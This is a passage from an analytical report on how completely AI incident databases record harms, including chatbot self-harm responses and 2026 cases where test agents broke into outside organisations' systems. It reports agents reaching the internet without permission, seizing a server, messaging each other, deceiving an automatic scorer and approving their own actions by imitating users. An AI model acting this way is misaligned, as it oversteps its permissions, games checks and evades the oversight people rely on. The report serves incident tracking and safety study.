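The FBI's totals cover investment fraud of every kind, so they overstate the difference. In 2025 the FBI reported separately on AI for the first time. About 4,400 investment-fraud complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million. That is about 200 complaints for each of the 21 AIID entries. The gap in victims could be smaller, because one AIID entry may describe a campaign that deceived thousands of people. The language model's estimate for the 21 entries ranged from 23 victims to 970,166. The gap could also be larger, because most victims never complain. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only 4.8% of people who fall for mass-market fraud report it to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints service.

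AIID's scam entries and the FBI's complaints both rose by about half between 2024 and 2025. This is a closer match than in California, but two years are too few to rule out coincidence, and AIID's total depends partly on how hard its editors search for scams.

Verizon's figures show that a larger record can also have selection problems. Breaches at large financial firms appear to have more than halved, but breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to noise and to changes in which organisations gave Verizon data. Verizon also doesn't record which financial breaches involved AI. The researchers assumed that nearly all sophisticated attacks now involve AI, and concluded that the evidence could not support any trend.

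AIID has more entries on wrongful arrests than the specialist list does. Both depend on cases that reached a court or the press, so neither is complete. A better record would have to start with police facial recognition searches, but state and local forces, which conduct most of them, do not systematically report how many they run. A suspect may also never learn that facial recognition led the police to them.

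### Chatbot conversations about self-harm

The difference is far larger for conversations about suicide and self-harm. AIID and AIM hold only a few individual cases for 2024 and 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots responded inadequately to US users, by encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, in 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

No public source counts these conversations, so the researchers built the estimate from company figures and web statistics:

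1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and 850 million in December 2025. The researchers filled in the months between by drawing straight lines.
2. About 18% of ChatGPT's users were in the United States, and ChatGPT received between 60% and 75% of web traffic to the main chatbots. This gives about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
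3. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applied to all chatbots, this gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
4. OpenAI also published comparisons of how well its models respond. From these, the researchers took 60% of responses to be inadequate until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October, after an update.

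The last step is the weakest. OpenAI measured these failure rates on what it calls "challenging" conversations about suicide and self-harm. If the company chose conversations that are difficult for its models, the models may do much better in ordinary use. OpenAI gave some of the results only as graphs or relative changes, and published none for models older than GPT-4o. Its models also tend to respond worse as a conversation gets longer, which the average failure rates may not show.

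The number of users is also doubtful. The total of 243 million weekly US users is close to the same paper's figure for all American adults who use the internet, 249 million. Many people probably use several chatbots and are counted more than once. But the estimate could also be too low, because one user may have several such conversations in a week.

There is still good evidence of a very large gap with the databases, although any estimate of its size is weakly supported. If the true failure rate were a tenth of the assumed one, chatbots would still have given 240,000 inadequate responses in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025. The 2025 total would be as low as a dozen only if chatbots had failed in just one relevant conversation in a million.

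However, the gap does not measure the share of injuries the press misses, because the estimate counts bad responses and nobody knows how many of them led to an injury.

The databases also show a different trend over time. The estimate rises 1.7-fold from 2024 to 2025, while the raw matches rise sixfold in AIID and almost tenfold in AIM. The yearly estimates also don't show a decline within 2025. On the researchers' own inputs, inadequate responses would have fallen from roughly 600,000 in July to about 130,000 in December, because the assumed failure rate dropped much faster than use grew. If OpenAI's measurements are right, its safeguards improved greatly during a year in which incident counts rose steeply. OpenAI measured its own models, which is a strong reason for caution, but the incident counts could not have revealed such an improvement even if it was real.

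### Harm to workers

Many harms have no fuller record, but comparing two incomplete sources can still show how much a count depends on how it is collected. On 1 August 2024, Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched for incidents of harm to workers and found 600 in AIM and 57 in AIID.

The tenfold difference is weak evidence of which database has better coverage of work. The 600 are American incidents from January 2023 onwards for which AIM's software had listed workers among those affected. About 210 of them (35%) carried the label "future threat", so they described harm that might happen. AIM also applied the worker label to employees who build AI systems, such as engineers under pressure from their managers.

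The 57 incidents come from all 721 that AIID then held, with no limit on country or year. AIID had no field for workers, so Ledford searched its news reports for terms such as "hiring", "firing" and "workplace". The search found 126 incidents, and Ledford selected by hand the 57 in which AI had already harmed workers or put them at risk in the workplace. Some terms were precise but matched few incidents. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" concerned labour, compared with only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation", a word that also appears in stories about payouts to consumers.

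News coverage affects which workers appear in the databases. AIM's worker incidents are concentrated in arts and entertainment, where 70% are future threats, and the Hollywood strikes over AI received heavy coverage. Actors and writers have unions, famous members and easy access to reporters. A warehouse worker whose shifts are set by software has none of these unless a union or a journalist takes up the case. Ledford concludes that neither database can support policy on labour. This seems right for claims about how common a harm is or which industries suffer most, but a regulator can still learn about a type of failure from a single entry, such as the one on Amazon's recruiting tool that ranked women lower.

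### Loss-of-control reports from users

The Loss of Control Observatory, which the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs with UK government support, gets its cases directly from people who use AI. It records cases with clear evidence of scheming (the covert pursuit of goals nobody gave the system) or related behaviour. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the observatory recorded more than 1,600 cases in the first seven months of 2026. That is more than the total number of incidents, of all kinds, that AIID had collected in over five years up to May.

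The observatory relies on users' posts on X about what happened to them. In a trial of this approach, researchers collected more than 183,000 transcripts of chatbot conversations and command-line sessions shared there between October 2025 and March 2026. They identified 698 scheming-related incidents, fewer than four per thousand transcripts.

A transcript can show what the user asked for and what the system did, which a news story often leaves out. It can also mislead, because users choose which part of a session to post and may leave out an instruction that explains the system's behaviour.

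Most of the cases would never make the news. In one, an Australian gym member's AI agent removed someone else from the waiting list for a popular class to give its user the place. According to Eastern Eye, other agents have imitated their users' writing style to approve their own actions. The observatory says that most of its cases caused no significant harm, so many would probably fall outside AIID's definition of an incident. They could still help show how well developers keep their systems within a user's instructions.

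Most of this year's cases came from software developers who use AI in their work. They give AI agents access to files and tools, can often read a log of what an agent did, and are used to posting about software faults. An office worker whose agent deletes the wrong emails may have no log and may assume the mistake was their own. The large share of programmers in the observatory's data is therefore weak evidence that agents misbehave more in programming than in other work.

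The observatory expects its figures to be too low because they include only cases that users notice, recognize as important and post about. It recorded more than 300 cases in July, almost twice as many as in June. Wider use of agents or greater willingness to post could explain the rise. In the earlier trial, monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over six months, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. Growing interest in the subject therefore probably doesn't explain the whole increase, though growing use of agents might.

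## Do the databases miss near misses and security lapses inside AI companies?

Databases built from news reports are likely to miss failures inside AI companies, because often the only witnesses work there. This is hard to test, since outsiders cannot list the failures that companies keep private. But some failures become public later, and researchers can then check how long that took and who disclosed them. Several became public in 2026, after AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computers during tests.

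### Six events that later became public

The table covers five events from 2026 and an older intrusion at OpenAI. "Not established" means that the date or record is uncertain, not that a database has no entry.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer knew | Disclosure | Known database entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face's systems | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 16 July, by the victim; 21 July, by OpenAI | AIID: one, by 24 July. AIM: at least five, 25 July to 6 August |
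| Anthropic's Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 30 July, by Anthropic | AIID: three, from 7 August |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | May 2026 | Not established | By the press; Google confirmed it about 19 September | Not established |
| An OpenAI agent enters a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | 18 June 2026 | Not established | 10 September, to the Australian government | AIID: one, probably from late September |
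| OpenAI pauses an internal deployment | Not established | By 20 July 2026 | 20 July, by OpenAI | Not established |
| A hacker enters OpenAI's internal messaging system | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | July 2024, by the press | Probably outside AIID's scope |

The dates in the first two rows come mainly from the companies' own reports, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The evidence on Google is thinner. Rankiteo, a website that collects breach reports, lists the case under 19 September. Only the disclosure date is clear for the paused deployment, so the comparisons below leave that case out.

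### What OpenAI knew before the intrusion

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its own monitoring flagged the intrusion. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the disclosure appeared, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, they found evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible for it. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate.

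OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs long before that. On 26 May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders linked to a cybersecurity test. The staff on call advised against stopping the test, saying it wasn't necessary. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server. They took the server offline, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

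Each of these was a security lapse that OpenAI could have treated as a near miss. On 6 July it privately told the maker of the server software about a flaw. The public did not learn about the activity going back to May until 5 August, when OpenAI staff described it at Black Hat, a security conference. That was ten weeks after the internal team's observation, and the intrusion was already public by then. If the agents had never reached Hugging Face, OpenAI would probably have had little reason to publish any of it.

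The account of these early warnings comes mostly from OpenAI. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, but Forlini reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7–13 July. The AI Incident Database's entry on the intrusion, *Incident 1604* (2026), provides one partial check from outside. It includes a New York Times article reporting that executives ignored two employees who had warned them about security months earlier.

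### Evidence that nobody had looked at

Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity tests on 23 July because of OpenAI's disclosure. No victim had alerted it. By the next day, its staff had identified three organisations whose systems Claude models had entered, with the earliest events dating from April. When Anthropic published its findings, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

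These events failed at the detection filter even though Anthropic already had the transcripts. Once its staff searched them, they found the breaches in about a day. They reviewed 141,006 test runs, of which six had led to a breach, or about one in 23,500. Before this active surveillance, passive surveillance had missed the earliest breaches for at least 12 weeks.

The reviewers looked only at runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and searched for only one kind of event, so the figure of one in 23,500 is not a general failure rate. The search also did not produce a complete list of Anthropic's cases. A fourth, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, became public in September.

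Anthropic's three cases came from exercises it ran with Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks. According to Rankiteo, Google's case also came from an Irregular exercise, and both developers blamed an error in the set-up. If one contractor's mistake led to all of these breaches, entries under two developers' names may partly reflect a single cause. The developers would still share responsibility, since each could have checked the set-up before its model ran.

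### Press interest was not the main obstacle

Once these events were public, reporters covered them heavily. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1627* (2026), one of the three Anthropic entries, has 16 reports, 14 of them from news outlets such as Reuters, the Associated Press and the New York Times. The Hugging Face entry has 12. In September 2024, the whole database averaged about four reports per entry.

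Even Anthropic did not know about its three cases before 24 July, and it published them six days later. The press had therefore not rejected these breaches as too dull to cover.

Later and smaller events drew less coverage. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers*, a page that groups related entries, lists six reports for the Medicare portal, four for tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, three for a test in which a Meta model exploited a flaw in an outside service, and one for an OpenAI agent that compromised an internal chip-design server. According to Cai's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*, the AI Security Institute itself disclosed that agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions.

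The more recent events have had less time to attract follow-up stories, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since most of the coverage of Anthropic's cases appeared almost at once. The chip-design server case is probably the best guide to ordinary internal failures, because only OpenAI was harmed. AIID might have no entry for it if the only outlet that reported it had not done so. Press interest may therefore matter more for failures of this kind, especially as they become familiar.

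### Why typical delays are probably longer

OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' link to the intrusion one day after finding it, and Anthropic disclosed its three cases six days after finding them. For both companies, most of the delay on their side came before detection.

OpenAI knew about a 2023 intrusion for more than a year before it became public. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its AI designs from staff discussions. Executives told employees in April 2023 but decided not to tell the public, because the hacker had not taken information about customers or partners.

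The delay from event to disclosure was 12 weeks for Medicare, at least 13 for Anthropic's earliest cases and at least 15 for Google's. It is not clear when the developers in the Google and Medicare cases found out, so the delays could be due to slow detection or slow disclosure. The delay for Hugging Face was only five days, but it is a technology company whose monitoring caught the attack, and many organisations would not have noticed.

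The typical delay is probably longer than these, because the table can only include events that have already become public. Suppose ten breaches happen in April, and five become public after three months and the other five after 18. The average delay is 10.5 months, but anyone who checks that October sees only the first five and calculates an average of three months. Breaches that never become public are left out of the calculation. If a breach in the summer of 2026 took as long to become public as the 2023 intrusion, the public would not hear of it until late 2027.

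Events with an outside victim are also more likely to appear in the table. Hugging Face could publish a notice because the intruders were in its systems. When an agent damages only its developer's own servers, no outsider can complain, and the developer alone decides whether to publish.

California's AI safety law did not close this gap for the Hugging Face case. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered the case below the law's reporting threshold.

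### How the databases recorded the events

The databases added little delay. AIID's Hugging Face entry was online in Japanese by 24 July, three days after OpenAI's statement (AI Incident Database, *インシデント 1604*, 2026). AIID's editors created the first Anthropic entry on 7 August, eight days after Anthropic's post. The Medicare entry is number 1707, ten higher than the newest entry on AIID's front page in late September, so the editors probably added it around then or soon after.

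The dates in the entries are less reliable. Anthropic did not disclose when each of its breaches took place, so AIID's editors dated all three entries 30 July, the day of the announcement. They explain this in a note, but a chart drawn from the date field will show three breaches in July, although the earliest happened in April. Hugging Face's notice and OpenAI's disclosure had led Anthropic to look for older failures, but someone reading the chart could wrongly conclude that AI companies suddenly lost control of their test systems that month.

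AIM has at least five entries for the Hugging Face intrusion. The earliest known is OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), from 25 July. OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) followed a day later. In that entry, AIM's software wrongly dated the attack to 22 July, nine days after it had ended. Two more entries appeared on 28 July, as the press learned of other affected companies. One of them, OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), concerns a customer of a second technology firm. The fifth, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026), appeared on 6 August, the day after the Black Hat talk. AIM's four-day limit on adding articles to an event probably explains some of the extra entries.

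AIID's editors made one entry for the whole Hugging Face attack, including the harm to other companies, but three for Anthropic's breaches because each involved a different organisation and model. Both choices are reasonable, but the entry counts don't reflect the difference in scale. METR and Redwood found that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, whereas Anthropic's three entries cover six test runs.

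The Hugging Face entry also lacks some of the best evidence on developer practice. The editor's timeline starts in early July, so it leaves out the warnings of 26 May and 27 June. The 12 attached reports do not include OpenAI's technical report, which gives those dates, or the METR and Redwood analysis. Someone who read only the entry would learn that Hugging Face detected the attack, but not that an OpenAI team had seen related behaviour more than six weeks before the attack began.

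AIID also lacks a full account of why the attack happened. Its description mentions that the models accessed test solutions, and OpenAI also reports that they were looking for answers. METR and Redwood, which had the agents' raw reasoning, concluded instead that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) had warned that incident reporting usually lacks the activity logs and reasoning investigators need to identify a cause, because it relies largely on public information.

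### How many entries are near misses or hazards?

AIID accepts near misses, but the current share of its incidents that are near misses is unknown. In the early coding of 100 incidents, so many cases were unclear that the share could have been anywhere from 15% to 59%. A later AIID classification scheme separates harm that has occurred from harm that may still occur, but Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of AIID's schemes to the whole database.

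Hazards make up about 37% of AIM's entries, calculated from the totals that Mengesha and colleagues found. This does not mean that AIM is good at finding near misses, because the hazard category also covers flaws that nobody has exploited. AIM can record only what appears in the news, and internal failures seldom appear there. AIM's software classed the Hugging Face attack as an incident because the attack had done actual harm. If OpenAI had stopped its agents in June, AIM could have recorded at most a hazard, and only if a journalist had heard about it.

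A complete record would probably contain more near misses than harmful events, since people catch many failures before they do damage. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs three times before the one intrusion at Hugging Face. A single case that ended badly cannot establish a general ratio, but it shows how several internal warnings can remain unknown to the public until an outsider is harmed.

Other industries with serious accident risks collect near misses as a formal part of their safety work, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system of this kind for AI. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services, by Yan and colleagues, in which people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. An internal test has no customers to report failures, so the developer depends more on its monitors and on staff who read the transcripts.

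METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is closer to a near-miss record. It lists 44 cases in which an AI agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR scores each case by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it did to avoid detection, and 25 of the 44 involve both. AIID's core fields cover neither. METR began the list for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. The list is useful for studying how agents misbehave, but it has no denominator, so it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

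### Security lapses that no agent caused

The databases do record security problems in products when people outside the company can find them and have reason to publish them. For example, OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025) concerns three flaws in Gemini products that security researchers found and Google then fixed. AIID has an entry on passwords and access keys that Anthropic's coding assistant saved and that later appeared in public code repositories.

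Outsiders cannot inspect a developer's internal messaging system or the servers that hold its model weights. Even if a lapse there becomes public, it may not meet AIID's definition of an AI incident. In 2023, for example, a hacker entered OpenAI's messaging system and stole information about AI. No AI system is known to have played a part, so the event probably does not qualify.

Stealing a model's weights through ordinary hacking would be one of the most serious security breaches an AI developer can suffer, yet AIID could leave it out even if it were widely reported. The absence of such entries is therefore no evidence that developers keep their weights safe.

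### Are the missing failures trivial?

There is some support for the objection that most of what the databases miss does not matter. OpenAI reports that when its models cheat in training, they usually look up answers on public websites or in earlier versions of files, and that it has fixed the vast majority of the cheating methods it has seen. In Anthropic's review, more than 99.99% of the runs did not lead to a breach. A public database that listed every small failure in testing would also be very hard to use.

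But the staff who decide whether a failure is trivial can be wrong. OpenAI's responders knew about the activity of 27 June and let the test continue. In early July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of the server, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not see the significance of the agents' messages to one another. The intrusion at Hugging Face began within a week of the restart. OpenAI now concedes that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

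Companies also disclose some test failures voluntarily, often in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. The Washington Post's *An OpenAI agent acted on its own to hack another tech firm* notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic had previously said that their systems tried to cheat on tests or evade controls. Those statements warned readers that something like the July attack was possible.

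However, system cards would have missed much of what happened in 2026. The model that did most to drive the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and one of Anthropic's three cases involved a similar internal model. Developers write system cards for releases, so models like these don't get one. Anthropic published a card for Mythos 5, another of the models involved, in June, but did not discover that model's breach until 24 July. Developers also choose what goes into their system cards. A general remark in a card that a model sometimes tries to cheat would probably not become an AIID entry, because the editors require a specific event.

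A stronger version of the objection is that failures in testing are weak evidence about the products people use. OpenAI runs its cybersecurity tests without some of the safeguards in its public products. It reports that in one such test, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software can reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. If OpenAI's own measurement is right, the Hugging Face attack is poor evidence about ChatGPT's safety. It is much better evidence about whether OpenAI can contain and monitor a powerful model during testing, which is also part of developer practice.

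It is also possible that serious failures always become public eventually and the databases miss only minor ones. The 2026 cases cannot show whether this is true, because they would not include a serious failure that stayed secret. An outside expert quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (2026) suspected that some companies may not have been as forthcoming as OpenAI and Hugging Face, but he did not name a case. Even if every serious failure eventually became public, the delay would matter to anyone who used the databases in the meantime. On 15 July 2026, AIID had no entry for any of the break-ins described here, although agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already entered other organisations' systems.

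## Does a developer with more entries have worse safety practices?

A developer with more entries does not necessarily have worse safety practices. The number of entries also depends on how many people use the developer's products, how easily others can identify those products, and how hard the developer looks for its own failures. A single entry, or a series of entries about the same failure, can be better evidence of a developer's practices than the total.

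### A ranking of chatbots

The news site Cybernews checked which AI products were named in the 346 incidents that AIID then held for 2025. Voice&Data reports that ChatGPT appeared in 35 incidents, and Grok, Claude and Gemini in 11 each.

The number of people using ChatGPT, and not only carelessness, could explain why OpenAI has about three times as many entries as xAI, Anthropic or Google. ChatGPT has far more users than most chatbots, and Mengesha and colleagues put its share of web traffic to the main chatbots at 60% to 75%. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* points out that even a small error rate can affect thousands of people when a chatbot has millions of users.

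The traffic shares allow a rough correction. If ChatGPT had 60% to 75% of the traffic, all its rivals together had 25% to 40%.

| | If ChatGPT had 60% of traffic | If ChatGPT had 75% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: entries per 1% of traffic | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Grok, Claude and Gemini together: entries per 1% of traffic | At least 0.83 | At least 1.32 |

The three rivals together had at least 1.4 times as many entries per visit as ChatGPT, though some of them may not have had a higher rate individually. To match ChatGPT's rate, a rival with 11 entries would need 31% as much traffic as ChatGPT, or 19% to 24% of total traffic. At most two of the three could have had that much, so at least one had a higher rate than ChatGPT.

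This does not produce a better safety ranking. Web traffic leaves out phone apps and chatbots built into other products, such as Grok on X, and a different measure of use could change the order again.

Most of the 346 entries named no AI system, and 179 involved deepfakes. Someone who has a disturbing conversation with ChatGPT knows which chatbot it was, but the victim of a cloned voice rarely learns what software the criminal used. If criminals had used one rival's tools in 24 of the deepfake incidents, about one in seven, without anyone finding out, that rival's true total would have been 35 instead of 11, the same as ChatGPT's.

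The ranking also changes if one counts companies instead of products. Allmendinger and colleagues pooled incidents from three databases and linked more of them to OpenAI than to any company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) except Alphabet, Google's parent. Alphabet's total covers much more than Gemini. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) matched AIID incidents to companies listed in the United States and found 86 for Alphabet, including 17 from its robotaxi company Waymo.

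Finally, a tally gives every entry the same weight. The 35 ChatGPT incidents range from copyright disputes in German courts to concerns about the mental health of people who use the chatbot for long periods. A safety team might have prevented some of the harm to users, but the copyright cases are weak evidence about that team's work.

### Developer, deployer and misuser

Even an accurate entry can count against the wrong company. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed all 962 incidents then in AIID, with their 4,743 reports. In almost 45% of incidents, the same organisation developed and deployed the system, so it controlled both the system and its use, although a user may still have misused it.

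Responsibility is harder to divide when the developer and the deployer are different organizations. One AIID entry concerns an algorithm for predicting sepsis that made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. The developer's spokesperson replied that customers could tailor the model to their own practice. The entry would be evidence about the developer if the model was poor from the start, but about the hospital if the hospital had adjusted it badly. The two sides' statements are not enough to determine which is true.

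Neither party was known in 9.4% of incidents, and 80% of those involved deepfakes. A developer that marks its images so that investigators can trace them would be named in incidents where the developer of an untraceable tool would not, so this precaution would make its safety record look worse.

Misuse causes a further problem because AIID has no separate core field for the misuser. Allmendinger and colleagues describe an incident in which hackers exploited one of Meta's AI systems. AIID lists the hackers as deployers alongside Meta, so anyone who counts incidents by deployer will count the attackers and their target in the same way. The attack may still reveal a weakness in Meta's defences, but readers have to check the details of the incident to find out.

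Chincholikar and Chawla measured how often a company's link to an incident was weak. They matched 307 of the 1,389 AIID incidents dated 2019 to 2026 to 21 listed companies. In 222 of the 307, the company both developed and deployed the system. In 14 it only hosted other people's content or use, and in 8 it was merely mentioned, for example as the party harmed. These 22 weak links make up 7% of the matched incidents, but they are unevenly spread across companies. Microsoft was merely mentioned in 5 of its 35 incidents, while none of Tesla's 36 had a weak link.

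The unmatched incidents are a larger concern. For 398 of the 1,389 incidents, AIID listed only individuals or generic actors such as "scammers", and for another 400 the researchers could not confidently identify the organisation. More than half of the incidents therefore cannot be counted in a ranking of companies.

Incidents that name several companies are also hard to assign to just one. The researchers kept one company per incident and had a second person repeat the matching for 80 difficult cases without seeing the first result. The two disagreed in 14 cases, all among the 27 incidents with more than one listed company to choose from, so they disagreed on about half of those incidents. A review upheld the original choice in ten of the 14.

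AIM's automatic classification can attribute harm to AI when AI's role is in doubt. One OECD entry covers an outage that disrupted governments, businesses and critical infrastructure around the world. The software classed it as an AI incident because an AI system was among the affected services, although the company denied that AI had caused the failure. The company has an interest in denying it, but an AI service can go down in an outage without having caused it.

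### Why a careful company can have more entries

Better attribution would still leave the direction of the bias uncertain. Suppose two carmakers have the same crash rate and report every crash they know of, but only one receives crash data automatically from its cars. That company will report more crashes and look worse in a ranking. Similarly, AIID has three entries for break-ins by Anthropic's models largely because the company searched its old test records.

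English hospitals provide a better test, because many similar institutions report to one system and researchers can compare the reports with other measures of quality. Staff in the National Health Service (NHS) use the National Reporting and Learning System to report events that harmed or could have harmed a patient. In *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data*, Hutchinson, Young and colleagues (2009) tracked the reporting rates of all of England's acute hospitals, which provide short-term inpatient treatment, from the time each joined the system. They compared these rates with other data on safety and quality.

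Hospitals that reported more incidents tended to have a better safety culture, according to the NHS staff survey. They also had better risk-management ratings from the NHS Litigation Authority, which handled negligence claims. Falls made up a smaller share of their reports, which suggests that their staff reported more of the other kinds of incident. Reporting rates had no apparent link with death rates adjusted for the mix of patients.

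Reporting also rose steadily over the study's 18 months, as hospitals got used to the system. If hospital safety changed little in that time, the rise came from staff reporting a larger share of incidents.

Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, repeated the test with much more data. They obtained 5,879,954 reports from 148 acute hospital trusts (the bodies that run NHS hospitals) between 2003 and 2013. Of these reports, 70.3% described events that did no harm. For 2011, they calculated each trust's reports per 100 admissions and compared this rate with staffing, deaths, patients' ratings, litigation and the staff survey. The median rate was 5.87.

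| Measure for each trust | Correlation with reporting rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted death rate | −0.01 | 0.91 |
| Patients' overall rating | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Staff say the trust encourages reporting | 0.26 | Below 0.01 |
| Staff say it tells them about incidents | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Staff say it punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 | 0.03 |
| Staff say they have seen an incident in the last month | 0.09 | 0.29 |

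The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real link. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the reporting rate was linked to how trusts treated people who reported incidents, but not to deaths, patients' ratings or how many staff had seen an incident. Howell and colleagues concluded that nobody should use reporting rates to judge a hospital's safety, although England's hospital regulator was already examining them for that purpose.

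The links with culture are weak. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in trusts' rankings. The study's abstract also states that hospitals with more reports faced fewer litigation claims, but the paper's tables show no statistically significant link. The evidence therefore does not support the opposite rule, that more reports mean a safer hospital.

Reports of actual harm may be more informative than the total number of reports. Trusts with more doctors per bed reported less harm, and those with more litigation claims per bed reported more. The researchers tested many relationships, so one or two such findings could be due to chance. Still, candour plausibly affects reports of serious harm less than it affects the total, because a death is harder to overlook or hide than a near miss.

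Hospital staff report their own incidents, whereas most AIID entries come from journalists, which weakens the comparison between hospitals and AI developers. A company that discourages its staff from reporting still cannot stop users from posting screenshots. Candour probably has little effect on the number of entries about a public chatbot's rude answers, but it has a much larger effect on the number about failures inside a company.

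The hospital researchers compared rates per admission across institutions that do much the same work, and those rates still did not identify the safer hospitals. Raw AIID counts have no denominator and mix search engines, cars and chatbots, so there is even less reason to trust them as a ranking of developers' safety.

### What a single entry can prove

One well-documented entry can refute a claim that a failure never happens. For example, AIID records a chatbot on an eating-disorder helpline that advised people to diet. Developers of similar helplines can use the entry to test for this failure before release, even if AIID has missed many other failures.

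The strength of the evidence for an incident depends on the quality of its sources, not their number. One heavily covered entry concerns fake nude images of girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey. Richards and colleagues note that police never recovered any of the images, although some students and staff reported seeing them in private chats. The events may well have happened as the students described, but dozens of news stories about the same allegation do not make it more certain.

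A thorough investigation can reveal far more about a developer's practices. Richards and colleagues cite Macrae's 2022 study of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, including problems with the company's organisation and its staff's beliefs as well as the technology. Macrae could do this because transport regulators had investigated the crash and published reports. Most AIID incidents have no comparable investigation.

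This lack of detail is the main point of dispute about the database's value. Critics including Durso and colleagues, Lupo, Shrishak, and Turri and Dzombak argue that news reports rarely contain enough detail about a failure for another developer to avoid repeating it. AIID's editors say its goal is to make similar incidents less likely to recur. They respond to the lack of technical detail with a classification scheme in which experts record a system's purpose, its methods and the likely causes of its failure, and mark each of these as known or only possible.

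Richards and colleagues wrote in 2025 that experts had not given any incidents speculative labels, but the editors had earlier reported that 188 incidents had classifications under the scheme. The two papers may be describing different kinds of label.

The critics are right about most entries. The editors acknowledge that reports on crashes of the same car model often lack the technical details needed to distinguish their causes. A car that brakes for no reason on a motorway and one that misreads a stop sign need different repairs, but a news story may say only that the car crashed in self-driving mode.

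However, developers can sometimes prevent a repeat without knowing the technical cause. The builder of a new helpline chatbot can test it for dieting advice without knowing why the earlier chatbot gave it, and can keep a human in charge if the chatbot fails. Entries are most useful for deciding what to test, and much less so for repairing a fault or judging whether the original developer should have caught it.

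### Repeated failures after a warning

A series of similar entries can show something a single entry cannot, because a developer knows about a problem after the first widely reported failure, and later failures of the same kind show that it has not eliminated the problem. Richards and colleagues found 41 Tesla crashes in AIID. In several, the car hit an emergency vehicle, including one in Indiana where a Tesla on Autopilot ran into the back of a parked fire truck and a passenger died.

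Such a sequence raises a fair question about how Tesla responded to the early crashes. It does not show whether crashes became more or less frequent per mile, or whether they share a cause. A reader would also need to know which software version each car was running, because a crash under an old version may not be evidence of whether a later repair worked.

Company filings can help establish what a developer knew. Allmendinger and colleagues compared incidents with the risks that companies had described to investors. Tesla had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents, compared with 44% for Alphabet and 41% for Meta. Tesla would therefore find it hard to claim that crashes involving its driver-assistance features were unforeseeable. But a warning to investors does not show that a company was careless, since a careful company would also disclose a risk it was working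 hard to reduce.

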